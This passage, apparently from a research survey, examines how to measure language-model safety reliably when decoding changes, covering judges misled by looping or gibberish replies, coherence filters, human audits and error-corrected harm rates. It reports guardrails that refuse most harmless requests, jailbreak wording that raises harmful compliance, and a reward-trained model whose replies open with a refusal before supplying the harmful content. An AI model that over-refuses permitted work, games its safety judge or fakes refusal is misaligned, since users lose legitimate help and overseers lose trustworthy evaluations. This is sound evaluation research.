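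The replies may also explain part of the difference in scores. If a reply starts by appearing to agree and then turns into a warning, the length limit could cut it off before the warning and make it look like compliance, so the higher score would be wrong. The lower score would be wrong if a longer reply contains usable instructions that the judge misses among the other text.

The models and judges of 2024 have been replaced, so the size of the effect may be different today, but limits on reply length still vary widely. Howard and colleagues stopped replies at 128 tokens, while Cao and colleagues allowed 600 on one benchmark and 256 on another. A decoding change can alter reply length even under a fixed limit, for instance when a reply loops until it reaches the limit. Measured harm could then fall for the same reason as in HarmBench, without any change in how much usable help the replies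 contain.

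## Checks on the outputs: text quality, length and harmless requests

Running a looped model at fewer loops changes the length of its replies and how well formed they are, so Azizi and colleagues had to separate both effects from any change in safety. Their October 2026 study found more harm at fewer loops. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a reasoning model designed for four loops, gave real help with 3.8 per cent of harmful requests at four loops and 20.5 per cent at two. Its score on grade-school maths fell only from 77.5 to 69.2 per cent. The increase in harm might reflect a change in the measurement rather than in the model, and the same doubt applies when a decoding change appears to lower harm.

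At each depth, the model received 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and decoded greedily, with a limit of 512 tokens. The guard model Qwen3Guard and a simple check for common refusal openings labelled the replies.

### A filter based on word statistics

The guard model rates content and cannot detect whether an answer is well formed. When the researchers asked Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop how to get past plagiarism detection software, it wrote about "the use of bypassing bypasses" and then repeated ".com" more than 180 times. The guard labelled this answer as harmful help, presumably because the text stays on topic and contains no refusal.

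Azizi and colleagues therefore keep an answer only if its rep-3 is at most 0.25 and its adjacent-word duplication is at most 0.02. The plagiarism answer fails both tests, with scores of 0.65 and 0.64. The team chose the thresholds by looking at full-depth output, and the filter keeps 92 to 100 per cent of that output. This is sensible, because someone who chose thresholds after seeing the harm scores could pick the ones that gave a striking result.

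Filtering out broken text reduced the paper's main finding, an apparent loss of safety with fewer loops, by about a fifth. Going from four loops to one lowered the refusal gap of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking by 0.863 before filtering and by 0.694 after.

However, word statistics detect only repetition. The researchers asked a version of Ouro-1.4B with extra safety training to write a scam email. Run with one loop, the model apologised, offered a template anyway, and then produced more than 70 empty numbered lines. Because each number is different, rep-3 was only 0.02 and the answer passed, and the guard labelled it harmful.

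### Gibberish that passed the filter

The more serious failure is in the control experiment, where Azizi and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, with some of its layers removed. All the safety figures below are from answers that passed the filter.

| Layers used | Answers to harmful prompts that passed | Real help, harmful prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
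| All | 99.6% | 8.9% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| Three quarters | 21.9% | 1.8% | 55.6% | 0.8% |
| Half | 93.5% | 6.2% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| A quarter | 81.5% | 4.7% | 99.4% | 0% |

At three quarters of its depth, the model mostly repeated itself, and the filter removed most of its answers. At half and a quarter of its depth, it was at least as badly damaged, but most of its answers passed the filter. A published transcript shows why. At a quarter of its depth, the model answered a request about insider trading with long strings of letters that don't form words, which the guard labelled a refusal. No three-word sequence recurs and no word appears twice in a row, so both repetition scores are 0.00, the best possible.

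The filter classed four fifths of this model's answers to harmful prompts as coherent, and the collapse was visible only in its answers to the harmless prompts and the maths problems.

A language model can also check text quality. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) uses a separate prompt, alongside its safety judge, to check for gibberish and broken syntax. The prompt contains the reply but not the request, so an alarming request can't influence the verdict. This check would very probably catch strings of meaningless letters, though perhaps not the empty template. Running such a check on replies to harmless requests gives the benign garble rate, which a refusal count can miss.

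### The bias from discarding answers

Excluding broken answers from the harm rate also changes which answers the rate describes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 harmful prompts and refuses the other 70. After a decoding change, 60 answers are broken, 10 are harmful and 30 are refusals. The harm rate falls from 30 to 10 per cent if all answers are counted, a drop of two thirds, but only to 25 per cent if broken answers are excluded, a drop of a sixth.

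Even the smaller fall may not mean that the model refuses more often. If the change broke 20 of the 30 harmful answers and 40 of the 70 refusals, it would produce these numbers without turning any harmful answer into a refusal. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, which gives them more chances to start looping. The bias can also raise the measured rate. If all 60 broken answers had been refusals, the rate among coherent answers would have risen to 75 per cent, with the same 30 harmful answers as before.

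Both rates can be calculated from Azizi and colleagues' results, and they sometimes move in opposite directions. Each row below starts from 260 harmful prompts.

| Model and depth | Answers kept | Flagged, before filtering | Harmful, share of coherent answers | Coherent and harmful, share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | 259 | 8.8% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 24 layers | 37 | 10.0% | 27.0% | 3.8% |
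| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, four loops | 260 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, one loop | 98 | 55.8% | 62.2% | 23.5% |

After four of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers were removed, the share of coherent answers that were harmful tripled, but the share of all prompts that received a coherent, harmful answer fell by more than half. The unfiltered rate, which also counts incoherent answers, hardly changed. Azizi and colleagues advise against giving much weight to the results from this setting, which rest on 37 answers from a model that solved 6 per cent of the maths problems.

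For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking the direction is clear, because even the lowest estimate of the harm rate at one loop is far above 3.8 per cent. The guard flagged 145 answers at one loop, of which 61 were coherent. If its labels on the coherent answers are right and there were no other harmful answers among those it didn't flag, the true harm rate is between 23.5 per cent, if none of the broken answers it flagged were usable, and 55.8 per cent, if all of them were.

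Studies should therefore report both rates and the number of answers discarded. Someone should also read a sample of the discarded answers, because a filter will remove a reply that gives usable instructions and then loops. As a further precaution, Azizi and colleagues base their claims about harmful help on settings where the filter kept at least 85 per cent of answers. In those settings, filtering changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points.

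### Forced answers and equal lengths

The forced-answer protocol is for reasoning models that reach the token limit before they answer. Azizi and colleagues cap the reasoning and insert the marker that ends it, so that every prompt gets an answer at every depth, and they score only that answer.

For each prompt, the equal-length protocol cuts these forced answers from every depth to the length of the shortest one, so length can't explain a difference between depths. If a prompt produced answers of 40, 200 and 300 words at three depths, the judge would receive 40 words of each.

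| Refusal gap, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, before filtering | One loop | Two loops | Four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | −0.040 | 0.635 | 0.823 |
| Forced answer | 0.117 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
| Equal length | 0.062 | 0.637 | 0.826 |

The three protocols give nearly the same values at two or more loops. At one loop, where the most text is broken, they differ by up to 0.16, but all three show a large fall. This is good evidence that neither length nor unfinished reasoning produced the result.

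The equal-length protocol probably understates harm in some cases. The shortest answer to a harmful prompt will often be a refusal, and cutting a long set of instructions to 40 words may leave only its introduction. The protocol therefore works best as a check on differences already found in full-length answers. A decoding change that seems safer only in the shortened answers may just have moved the harmful part further down the reply.

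### Comparing probabilities without a judge

The study's fourth measurement needs no generated text. For each harmful prompt, the benchmark supplies a sentence that starts to comply, such as "Sure, here is how to ...". Azizi and colleagues compare the probability that the model gives this sentence with the probability it gives a fixed refusal:

margin = log P(complying sentence) − log P(refusal)

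The margin is positive when the complying sentence is more probable. It is also calculated for harmless prompts, to subtract any general change in the model's tendency to refuse.

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence a higher probability on 77.0 per cent of harmful prompts at one loop and 40.5 per cent at four. On harmless prompts the figure barely changed, from 76.0 to 78.0 per cent. The average margin rose by 0.440 on harmful prompts and 0.137 on harmless ones, a difference of 0.303 (95 per cent interval 0.214 to 0.391) that a judge's error cannot explain.

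But the method missed the clearest case in the study. At one loop, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave real help with 34.4 per cent of harmful prompts, up from 3.5 per cent, and 96 per cent of its answers were coherent, yet its margin showed no effect. The measure covers only two sentences, and a model can refuse or comply using many others.

The sentence-preference measure also gives a misleading result for the broken model. At a quarter of its depth, Qwen3-1.7B preferred the complying sentence on 85 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 2.5 per cent at full depth. The guard labelled 95 per cent of the same model's coherent answers as refusals. Neither result accurately describes a model that writes meaningless letters. After subtracting the change on harmless prompts, the shift in preference was 0.877, almost three times that of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Judged on this number alone, the broken model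 would appear to have lost the most safety.

The probabilities show the breakdown. The log probability of the complying sentence fell from −2.83 to −13.17, which makes it about 31,000 times less likely. Researchers who use this method should therefore report each sentence's probability as well as the difference between the probabilities.

The comparison suits steering and reduced depth better than changes to the sampler. Sampling settings act only after the model computes its logits, so they can't change the margin unless researchers calculate it after applying the decoding rule. With top-p truncation, one or both sentences may then contain a discarded token and have a probability of zero.

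### Choosing the harmless requests

Almost any harmless question would have shown that Qwen3-1.7B could no longer write, but milder damage is easier to miss. Azizi and colleagues took half of their harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one on the same topic, and half from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A model that refuses whenever a subject sounds dangerous will do badly on both.

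*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, shows that testing a defence only on ordinary questions can hide an increase in refusals of harmless requests. Two existing defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, where the undefended model refused 12.22 per cent of requests, Self-Reminder refused 8.34 percentage points more and RPO 16.11 points more.

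*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which also counts partial refusals, found that needless refusals were consistently more common on XSTest than on Open Assistant, a set of ordinary requests. Ordinary requests are still worth including, because one rule-based defence refused a very large share of those too. Some defences behaved very differently across models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

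The format of a harmless request can affect whether a model refuses it as much as the subject does. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to resist instructions hidden in their input. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, these models often refused the second more than half of the time, and in some cases up to 90 per cent, although they handled the same tasks correctly one at a time. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a decoding change could also affect long or unusual prompts more than short questions.

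Harmless prompts should go through the same procedure as harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues did this with their encoded requests. When Cyrillic letters replaced Latin ones, four models refused between 91 and 99 per cent of harmful prompts and between 30 and 99 per cent of harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused similar shares of harmful prompts (99 and 91 per cent), but their refusal gaps (the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless one) were 0.00 and 0.61.

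They also calculated that, with 100 harmful prompts per model, four identical models would typically show a range of about 4 points by chance. The observed range of 8 points probably reflects a real difference, but it is much too small to rank the models by.

### An audit of guardrails

Many of the same researchers audited guardrails, the filters and added instructions that developers put around a model. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested several guardrails on five commercial models (*0%, 45%, or 99%*). They report that, on the three Gemini models, the configurations with the best safety scores refused 74 to 100 per cent of matched harmless requests.

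These configurations used SAGE, a defence that wraps the user's message in extra text, and attached an unrelated image to each request. The harmful requests were encoded as computer code or formal logic.

| Model | Successful attacks, SAGE and image | Harmless requests refused, no defence or image | Refused, image only | Refused, SAGE and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0–1% | 20% | 79% | 93% |
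| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–8% | 12% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–1% | 11% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0–3% | 3% | 63% | 23% |

A success rate of 0 or 1 per cent is much less impressive when the system also refuses every harmless request. But SAGE doesn't cause all of these refusals. On Flash-Lite, the image alone raised the refusal rate from 11 to 78 per cent, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 SAGE reduced it. Any study of a defence therefore needs to test the undefended model on harmless requests under the same conditions.

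The harmless requests in the table were in plain text, so it doesn't show how often the systems would refuse harmless requests in code or logic. The 74 per cent figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash also doesn't come from that model's safest setting. SAGE without the image let through slightly fewer attacks (1 to 3 per cent) and refused only 47 per cent of harmless requests.

In their audit, Zhang and colleagues mainly examined whether refusals came from the model or from a guardrail. A guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message, so they could count its blocks separately from the model's refusals. One text filter produced none of the refusals when the harmful request was inside an image, 41 to 45 per cent when it received the encoded text that an attacker would send, and 99 per cent when the evaluators gave it the request in plain language. Only the first two situations can occur in real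 use.

The same count would help with decoding methods that give a fixed refusal when every candidate reply fails a filter. If that refusal accounts for most of the drop in harm, the system is working mainly as a filter, and its effect on harmless requests depends on how often the filter is wrong.

### Testing whether the harm comes back

Repeated sampling tests whether harmful answers are gone or only less frequent. Larsen compared the label of a single reply with the label based on many replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two agreed 98.7 per cent of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.0. He recommends one reply per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a study combines several temperatures.

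These numbers are enough to find a model's usual response to a prompt, but not to find rare failures. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5 per cent of the time, the probability that ten replies include at least one harmful answer is only 0.40. Raising it to 0.95 takes 59 replies. Judge errors also change labels. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B's label changed on 81 prompts, and on at least nine of them it changed only because the judge was inconsistent.

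Azizi and colleagues repeated part of their study with sampling at temperature 0.7, using three random seeds. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop, harmful help averaged 33.2 per cent of coherent answers, compared with 62.2 per cent under greedy decoding. But the refusal gap also shrank, from 0.133 to 0.029, so the model refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate and had not become better at telling them apart. The published table doesn't give the share of sampled answers that passed the filter, so the selection of answers may also explain part of the fall in harmful help. At two loops, where nearly all greedy answers were coherent, the two decoding rules gave almost the same rate of harmful help.

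Another test is to restore the ordinary settings and run the prompts again. Since the weights are the same, measured harm should return to roughly its old level. If it doesn't, something other than the decoding change probably affected the first comparison. This is a risk with commercial models because their developers can alter them at any time. In the guardrail audit, Zhang and colleagues ran 18 configurations on more than one day with identical settings. Attack success differed between days by a median of 2 points and by as much as 10. A six-point fall, like the one in case A, could come from such drift.

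Partly reversing a decoding change can show why measured harm fell. In the earlier steering experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers reappeared when a lower steering strength made some of the text readable again, which suggests that harm had fallen because the text was broken. If the model keeps refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones over a wide range of settings, the reduction is more likely to come from real refusals.

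The most useful prompts to retest are those the model answered harmfully or refused before the decoding change. Howard and colleagues looked at prompts that seven models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and found that only 0.72 to 1.40 per cent of new replies at temperature 2.0 were harmful. A retest made up mostly of such prompts would show little harm whatever effect the decoding change had.

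### Harmfulness scores from inside the model

Judges make mistakes on broken text, so an alternative is to look at the model's internal state. Azizi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

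For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUROC was 0.986 at four loops and 0.967 at one loop, although the model had largely stopped refusing. For Qwen3-1.7B at a quarter of its depth, it was still 0.878. A model can therefore have a high AUROC whether it refuses, helps or writes gibberish.

In August 2026, Luo, Deng and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that such scores can even rank attacks backwards. They calculated a harmfulness score from a model's attention before it wrote anything, then compared the score with what the model wrote. Adding jailbreak wording to 100 harmful requests raised the share of harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B from 5 to 27 per cent. It also made the requests look less harmful by this score, whose AUROC for separating them from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

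Among the 100 altered requests, the score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220, so a randomly chosen failed attack would score higher than a randomly chosen successful one 78 per cent of the time. A filter set to block about 5 per cent of harmless prompts stopped 42.5 per cent of the failed attacks but only 14.8 per cent of the successful ones. It reduced the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23, but the share that succeeded rose from 27.0 per cent of all the altered requests to 35.4 per cent of those it let through.

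Luo and colleagues hypothesize that jailbreak wording weakens the internal features that the score relies on and separately makes the model more willing to comply. The reversal did not appear in replies from Mistral, which already complied with most harmful requests without a jailbreak; for those replies, the score was close to chance. The main result rests on 27 successes that an automated judge identified and no human checked. A second judge counted only 14 of them as successes, though the AUROC stayed at 0.220.

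A score computed before the model writes its first token couldn't show whether a change to the sampler had made replies safer, even if it ranked attacks correctly, because it is the same at every temperature and under every penalty. Luo and colleagues did better by training a classifier on whether attacks succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the altered requests and 0.725 on a different collection of prompts. But a new decoding rule can change which attacks succeed, so the classifier would need new labels from replies produced under that rule.

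## Checks on the judge: human labels, error correction and altered texts

People have to label some of the answers from a new decoding rule, because automated labels may contain the errors an audit is meant to find. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so it matters which answers people read.

### Reading the answers that the judge passed

In case A, where repetition hid harmful answers from the judge, a random sample of 100 answers the judge passed would contain about 12 harmful ones, compared with about 4 before the change. People need to read samples from both settings, because 12 misses in the new sample alone would not show whether the judge missed fewer before.

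Samples of 100 answers from each setting are rather small, because a difference of this size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. With 200 from each, the chance rises to about 80 per cent.

A random sample of the passed answers can contain no harmful ones even if the judge passed some. If a share r of the passed answers is harmful, n random answers are all harmless with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives an upper 95 per cent bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. If none of 100 sampled answers is harmful, the bound is about 3 per cent, or about 23 of the 755 passed answers in case A. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes a sample of 300 with no harmful answers.

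*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) includes a small audit of this kind. One annotator, who could not see the automated labels, read 100 replies drawn at random. Of the 68 that the system had labelled safe, the annotator judged one harmful. The true share of harmful replies among those labelled safe could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8 per cent.

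The same study has a separate label, "comprehension failure". The annotator checked 29 replies with this label and considered two harmful, which is another reason to sample the answers that a text-quality filter discards. The judge's reported confidence was high for every reply the annotator read, including those it mislabelled, so it would not have helped in choosing which replies to read.

Annotators should not know which setting produced an answer, because they may expect a new setting to be safer. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) sampled five or six replies from each of 36 combinations of model and configuration, and hid the model, configuration and automatic labels from two annotators. The annotators agreed on 182 of the 183 replies that both rated as clearly safe or unsafe. In a decoding audit, looping text will often reveal the setting, so hiding it can only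 partly prevent this bias.

People make labelling errors too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had reviewers relabel 84 replies on which its automated evaluator and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers overturned the first human label on 16 of 74 supposed misses and 2 of 10 supposed false alarms, so about a fifth of the evaluator's apparent errors were probably human errors. But relabelling only the disagreements can make the evaluator look better but never worse, because it leaves out any errors that the evaluator and the first labeller shared.

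Technical answers are harder to label. For *SciHazard*, a benchmark of hazardous science questions, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral candidates to rate answers to 173 questions. Their agreement on each answer's overall harm was only 0.568, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed more on whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.811) and whether the answer added anything to public knowledge (0.768). Separate questions like these should suit repetitive text, because annotators can rate how usable an answer is without weighing how badly it is written.

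Each sample took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate. At that rate, reading 100 passed answers would take almost 150 hours.

### The limits of labelling only flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit from March 2026 with 6,642 human labels, is the largest human check of safety judges considered here. The researchers tried 100 HarmBench requests with five attack methods on four open models, then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

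On a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, many of the judges' accuracy scores were close to the 50 per cent that random guessing would achieve. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58 per cent of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the topic, so a judge's accuracy on one source of text is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

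The paper describes its labelled replies as 1,437 harmful (78 per cent) and 5,205 harmless (22 per cent). The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22 per cent of the 6,642 total. The paper also reports that replies with higher human harm scores were rarer, which fits the counts.

People read only replies that the initial judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and almost four in five were harmless. This is strong evidence that most flags can be false alarms in tests with many attacks. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

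This selection also affects how to read the "coin flip" result. Before the decoding change, the judge in the invented example labels 93.5 per cent of all answers correctly. Suppose that an exact copy of this judge scored only answers that the original had flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless. The copy would flag them all and so be right about only the harmful half, an accuracy of 50 per cent. Near-chance accuracy on flagged answers can therefore mean that judges wrongly flag the same harmless answers, even if they do much better on ordinary refusals.

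The selection also means that the audit can check other judges for missed harm only on harmful replies that StrongREJECT flagged. Those are probably easier to recognise than the ones StrongREJECT missed.

The paper's correction has the same limit. It multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. In case A, the correction gives 27 per cent before the change and 21 per cent afterwards, although the true harm rate is 30 per cent both times. It removes the false alarms but does not add back the harmful replies the judge missed, so it would wrongly suggest that the change reduced harm.

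### Correcting the score for both kinds of error

A correction for both kinds of error follows from the earlier formula for measured harm:

q = (Se + Sp − 1)·p + (1 − Sp)

Subtracting (1 − Sp) from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In case A, measured harm after the change is 0.245 and the judge's specificity is 0.95. With the judge's old sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected estimate is 0.195/0.85, or 22.9 per cent. With the re-measured sensitivity of 0.70, it is 0.195/0.65, or 30 per cent, which is the true rate. Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity again on the changed outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model requires a "judge-invariance assumption". Reusing them for another decoding rule requires the same assumption, which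 case A violates.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction also needs a judge that does better than chance. If Se + Sp − 1 is only 0.2, a one-point error in measured harm moves the estimate by five points. The formula is no use if the judge flags nothing, as happened in a batch described in *Catching One in Five*. People confirmed 23 defects in that batch, but the correction gives an estimate of zero or less.

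Estimates also need an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge. In case A, the ordinary 95 per cent interval for measured harm after the change is about 21.8 to 27.2 per cent and excludes the true rate. This interval reflects only the chance variation in 1,000 verdicts.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers drew a new random sample of the papers, with replacement, and redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from distributions based on its human-labelled test cases. They then applied the correction, repeated these steps 10,000 times, and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. A decoding audit could do the same with prompts instead of papers, which would keep replies to the same prompt together. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for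 the interval and a way to divide the human labels between harmful and harmless answers that makes the interval narrower.

These intervals can be wide. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers at each setting in case A, or 400 in total. If the judge's error rates in the samples match its true ones, the corrected change in harm is zero. But the interval runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a real six-point fall.

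*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar problem in an actual experiment. An automatic scorer found a difference of 0.113 between two conditions. Correcting each condition separately reduced this to 0.032, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.197. The reference ratings came from a language model, and the interval doesn't account for that model's errors. In another of the study's comparisons, changing seven of 600 labels would have removed the difference.

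The calculation also allows for the possibility that a judge with a perfect test result is imperfect. If a judge catches all 20 harmful answers in a sample, its sensitivity could still be as low as 86 per cent under the exact version of the rule of three.

Researchers can avoid estimating sensitivity separately if people read random samples of both the flagged and the passed answers:

p = q × (harmful share of flagged answers) + (1 − q) × (harmful share of passed answers)

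After the change in case A, the estimated share of harmful answers is 0.245 × 0.857 + 0.755 × 0.119, or 0.30. With 100 flagged and 100 passed answers from each setting, again 400 labels, the interval for the change narrows to about ±7 points. This method is also easier to carry out, because finding 100 harmful answers requires reading more than 100. The same labels can be used to estimate sensitivity. Flagged harmful answers make up 0.21 of the total and all harmful answers 0.30, so the estimate is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70.

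### Adding and removing repetition

Human labels show how many harmful answers the judge missed but not why. An altered-text test can show whether repetition caused the misses. Researchers take answers that people have labelled harmful, add increasing amounts of repetition while keeping all the content, and have the judge score them again. They might write each step two, five and ten times, or leave the answer intact and add a loop of increasing length after it.

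A control version should add the same amount of varied, harmless text, because the judge's score might change due to length or filler instead of repetition. Researchers should also add repetition to harmless answers to see whether the judge wrongly labels them harmful.

*Style Over Substance* (2026) sets out a good way to analyse such tests, although the alterations it studies are wrappers around a reply. Its main measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly judged replies whose verdict changes after the alteration. Suppose a judge flags 90 of 100 harmful answers. After researchers add repetition, 52 of those become passes and two former passes become flags, leaving 40 flagged. The flip rate is 52/90, or 58 per cent. The researchers can then use McNemar's test to check whether a split as uneven as 52 to 2 could easily occur by chance, and here it could not.

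Some judges give different verdicts when they score the same text twice. The researchers therefore score the original replies three times with each judge that runs through an API, and they count a flip rate as a real effect only if it is clearly higher than the rate at which these repeated verdicts disagree.

The closest published evidence on repetition is about prompts rather than answers. *Overflip* (2026) found that repetition alone made five of nine guardrail models change at least one verdict from malicious to benign.

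Repetition that researchers add by hand may not resemble the loops that a model writes, so they should also remove the repetition from the new outputs and score them again. They should keep the first copy of each repeated passage, delete the rest, and check that no other content was lost.

This test can distinguish case A from cases B and C, but not B from C. In case A, the judge would flag 108 of the 120 repetitive harmful answers instead of 48, and measured harm would rise from 24.5 back to 30.5 per cent. In case C, the answers are refusals with no loops to remove, so measured harm would stay at 20.3 per cent. It should also stay near that level in case B, because removing the loops from a useless answer doesn't make it usable.

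SciHazard, from July 2026, shows how much the results of altered-text tests can vary. Li, Xiong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to alter answers to 200 harmful questions in three ways and checked the edits by hand. The first edit changed values such as temperatures so that the procedure would not work, which should lower the harm score. The second added irrelevant pseudoscientific steps and the third added safety warnings, and neither should change the score much. The table shows the average change in score when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge model.

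| Scoring method | Procedure made unworkable | Irrelevant steps added | Warnings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall harm rating | −1.6% | +17.4% | +5.1% |
| SafetyScore | −22.2% | +35.9% | +14.4% |
| StrongREJECT | −39.6% | +11.9% | +5.5% |
| DeepReject | −28.9% | −26.4% | −13.2% |
| DeHarm-Score | −26.9% | +1.4% | −0.8% |

The overall rating barely changed when the instructions stopped working, but it rose when the answer contained more scientific-sounding nonsense. DeHarm-Score, the paper's own method, behaved as intended. It checks an answer against a list of the steps and facts the task requires and searches the web to see how much is already public. Scoring each answer takes six calls to a language model and six to ten web searches.

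StrongREJECT's results depended heavily on the judge model. When the researchers added warnings, its score rose by 5.5 per cent with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge but fell by 53.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini as the judge, a decoding change that only made warnings more common could therefore look like a large safety gain. An altered-text test is valid only for the combination of rubric and judge model that produced the harm scores.

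None of these edits added repetition, so the figures can't be used to predict how the methods would score loops. The figures are also average changes, which can hide individual scores that move in opposite directions. Whether the first edit should lower a score depends on the standard of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looks for an intent to comply, so under its standard a recipe with the wrong temperature is still harmful.

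A judge can also do well on an altered-text test and still miss a good deal of harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability of a label instead of written text. They altered harmful replies by adding sentences, such as a claim that the content was safe. Across 801 altered replies, at most 1.7 per cent of the harmful verdicts flipped. But on unaltered text, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 replies that humans had labelled harmful.

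### Why a second judge may miss the same answers

WildGuard also confidently passed 16 of those 30 replies, and Llama Guard 3 passed 15, so either would have missed about half of the harmful replies that Jev confidently passed if used as a second judge. Lee, Moon and colleagues would have expected Jev and Llama Guard 3 to share only about three errors if their errors had been independent.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap between different kinds of judge. General language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort and with instructions about its known weaknesses. The researchers suggest several causes, including shared training data and disagreement among the human raters, but can't tell from their results which matter.

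Adding more judges gives diminishing returns. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

By this calculation, ten judges count as about 3.5 independent votes. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, about 2.2 independent votes from nine judges.

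Unanimous verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges sometimes agreed almost completely on a type of request but contradicted the human labels. When three judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17 per cent of the time.

Judges can also fail together on an unfamiliar format. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited seven safety judges on Chinese questions and answers. All seven caught fewer unsafe answers when the message was an acrostic, spelled out by the first characters of successive pieces of text. A majority vote gives little protection against an error that every judge makes. Loops might be another such format, although the audit didn't test them.

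Their own labelling procedure takes shared errors into account. Three language models first labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or disputed. Experts then inspected 20 per cent of the answers on which all three agreed, 40 per cent of those with a two-to-one split, and 80 per cent of those with three different labels. Most of the final labels still came from models, so the inspection reduces the effect of shared errors but does not remove it.

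A second judge can help people decide which replies to check for missed harm. Lee, Moon and colleagues had two annotators read 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged. By the final human label, 13.3 per cent were harmful. Among replies that both judges considered safe, the estimated share was 0.1 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain because people read only 98 of those replies. Most of the 60 flags were false alarms, and treating such flags as correct would have overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

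The annotators also often disagreed with each other, with agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They never both labelled as harmful a reply that Jev had confidently passed. This also weakens the same study's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, because some of those ten may have been borderline.

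Whether a problem is detected can depend on the choice of second judge. In another experiment, the same team trained a Llama model using WildGuard's scores as the reward. In one of two runs, the share of replies to harmful prompts that WildGuard passed with high confidence but gpt-oss-120b labelled harmful rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent. With Qwen3Guard as the second judge, the share hardly changed. Most of the replies behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies as unsafe. No human checked these replies, but they fit a pattern that a phrase matcher misses, in which harmful content follows a polite opening.

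A second judge should score the outputs from both settings. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), which presents a method that changes a model's weights, had a second judge score 400 replies from the trained model. That judge agreed with Llama Guard on 361 of them, mostly replies that both labeled safe.

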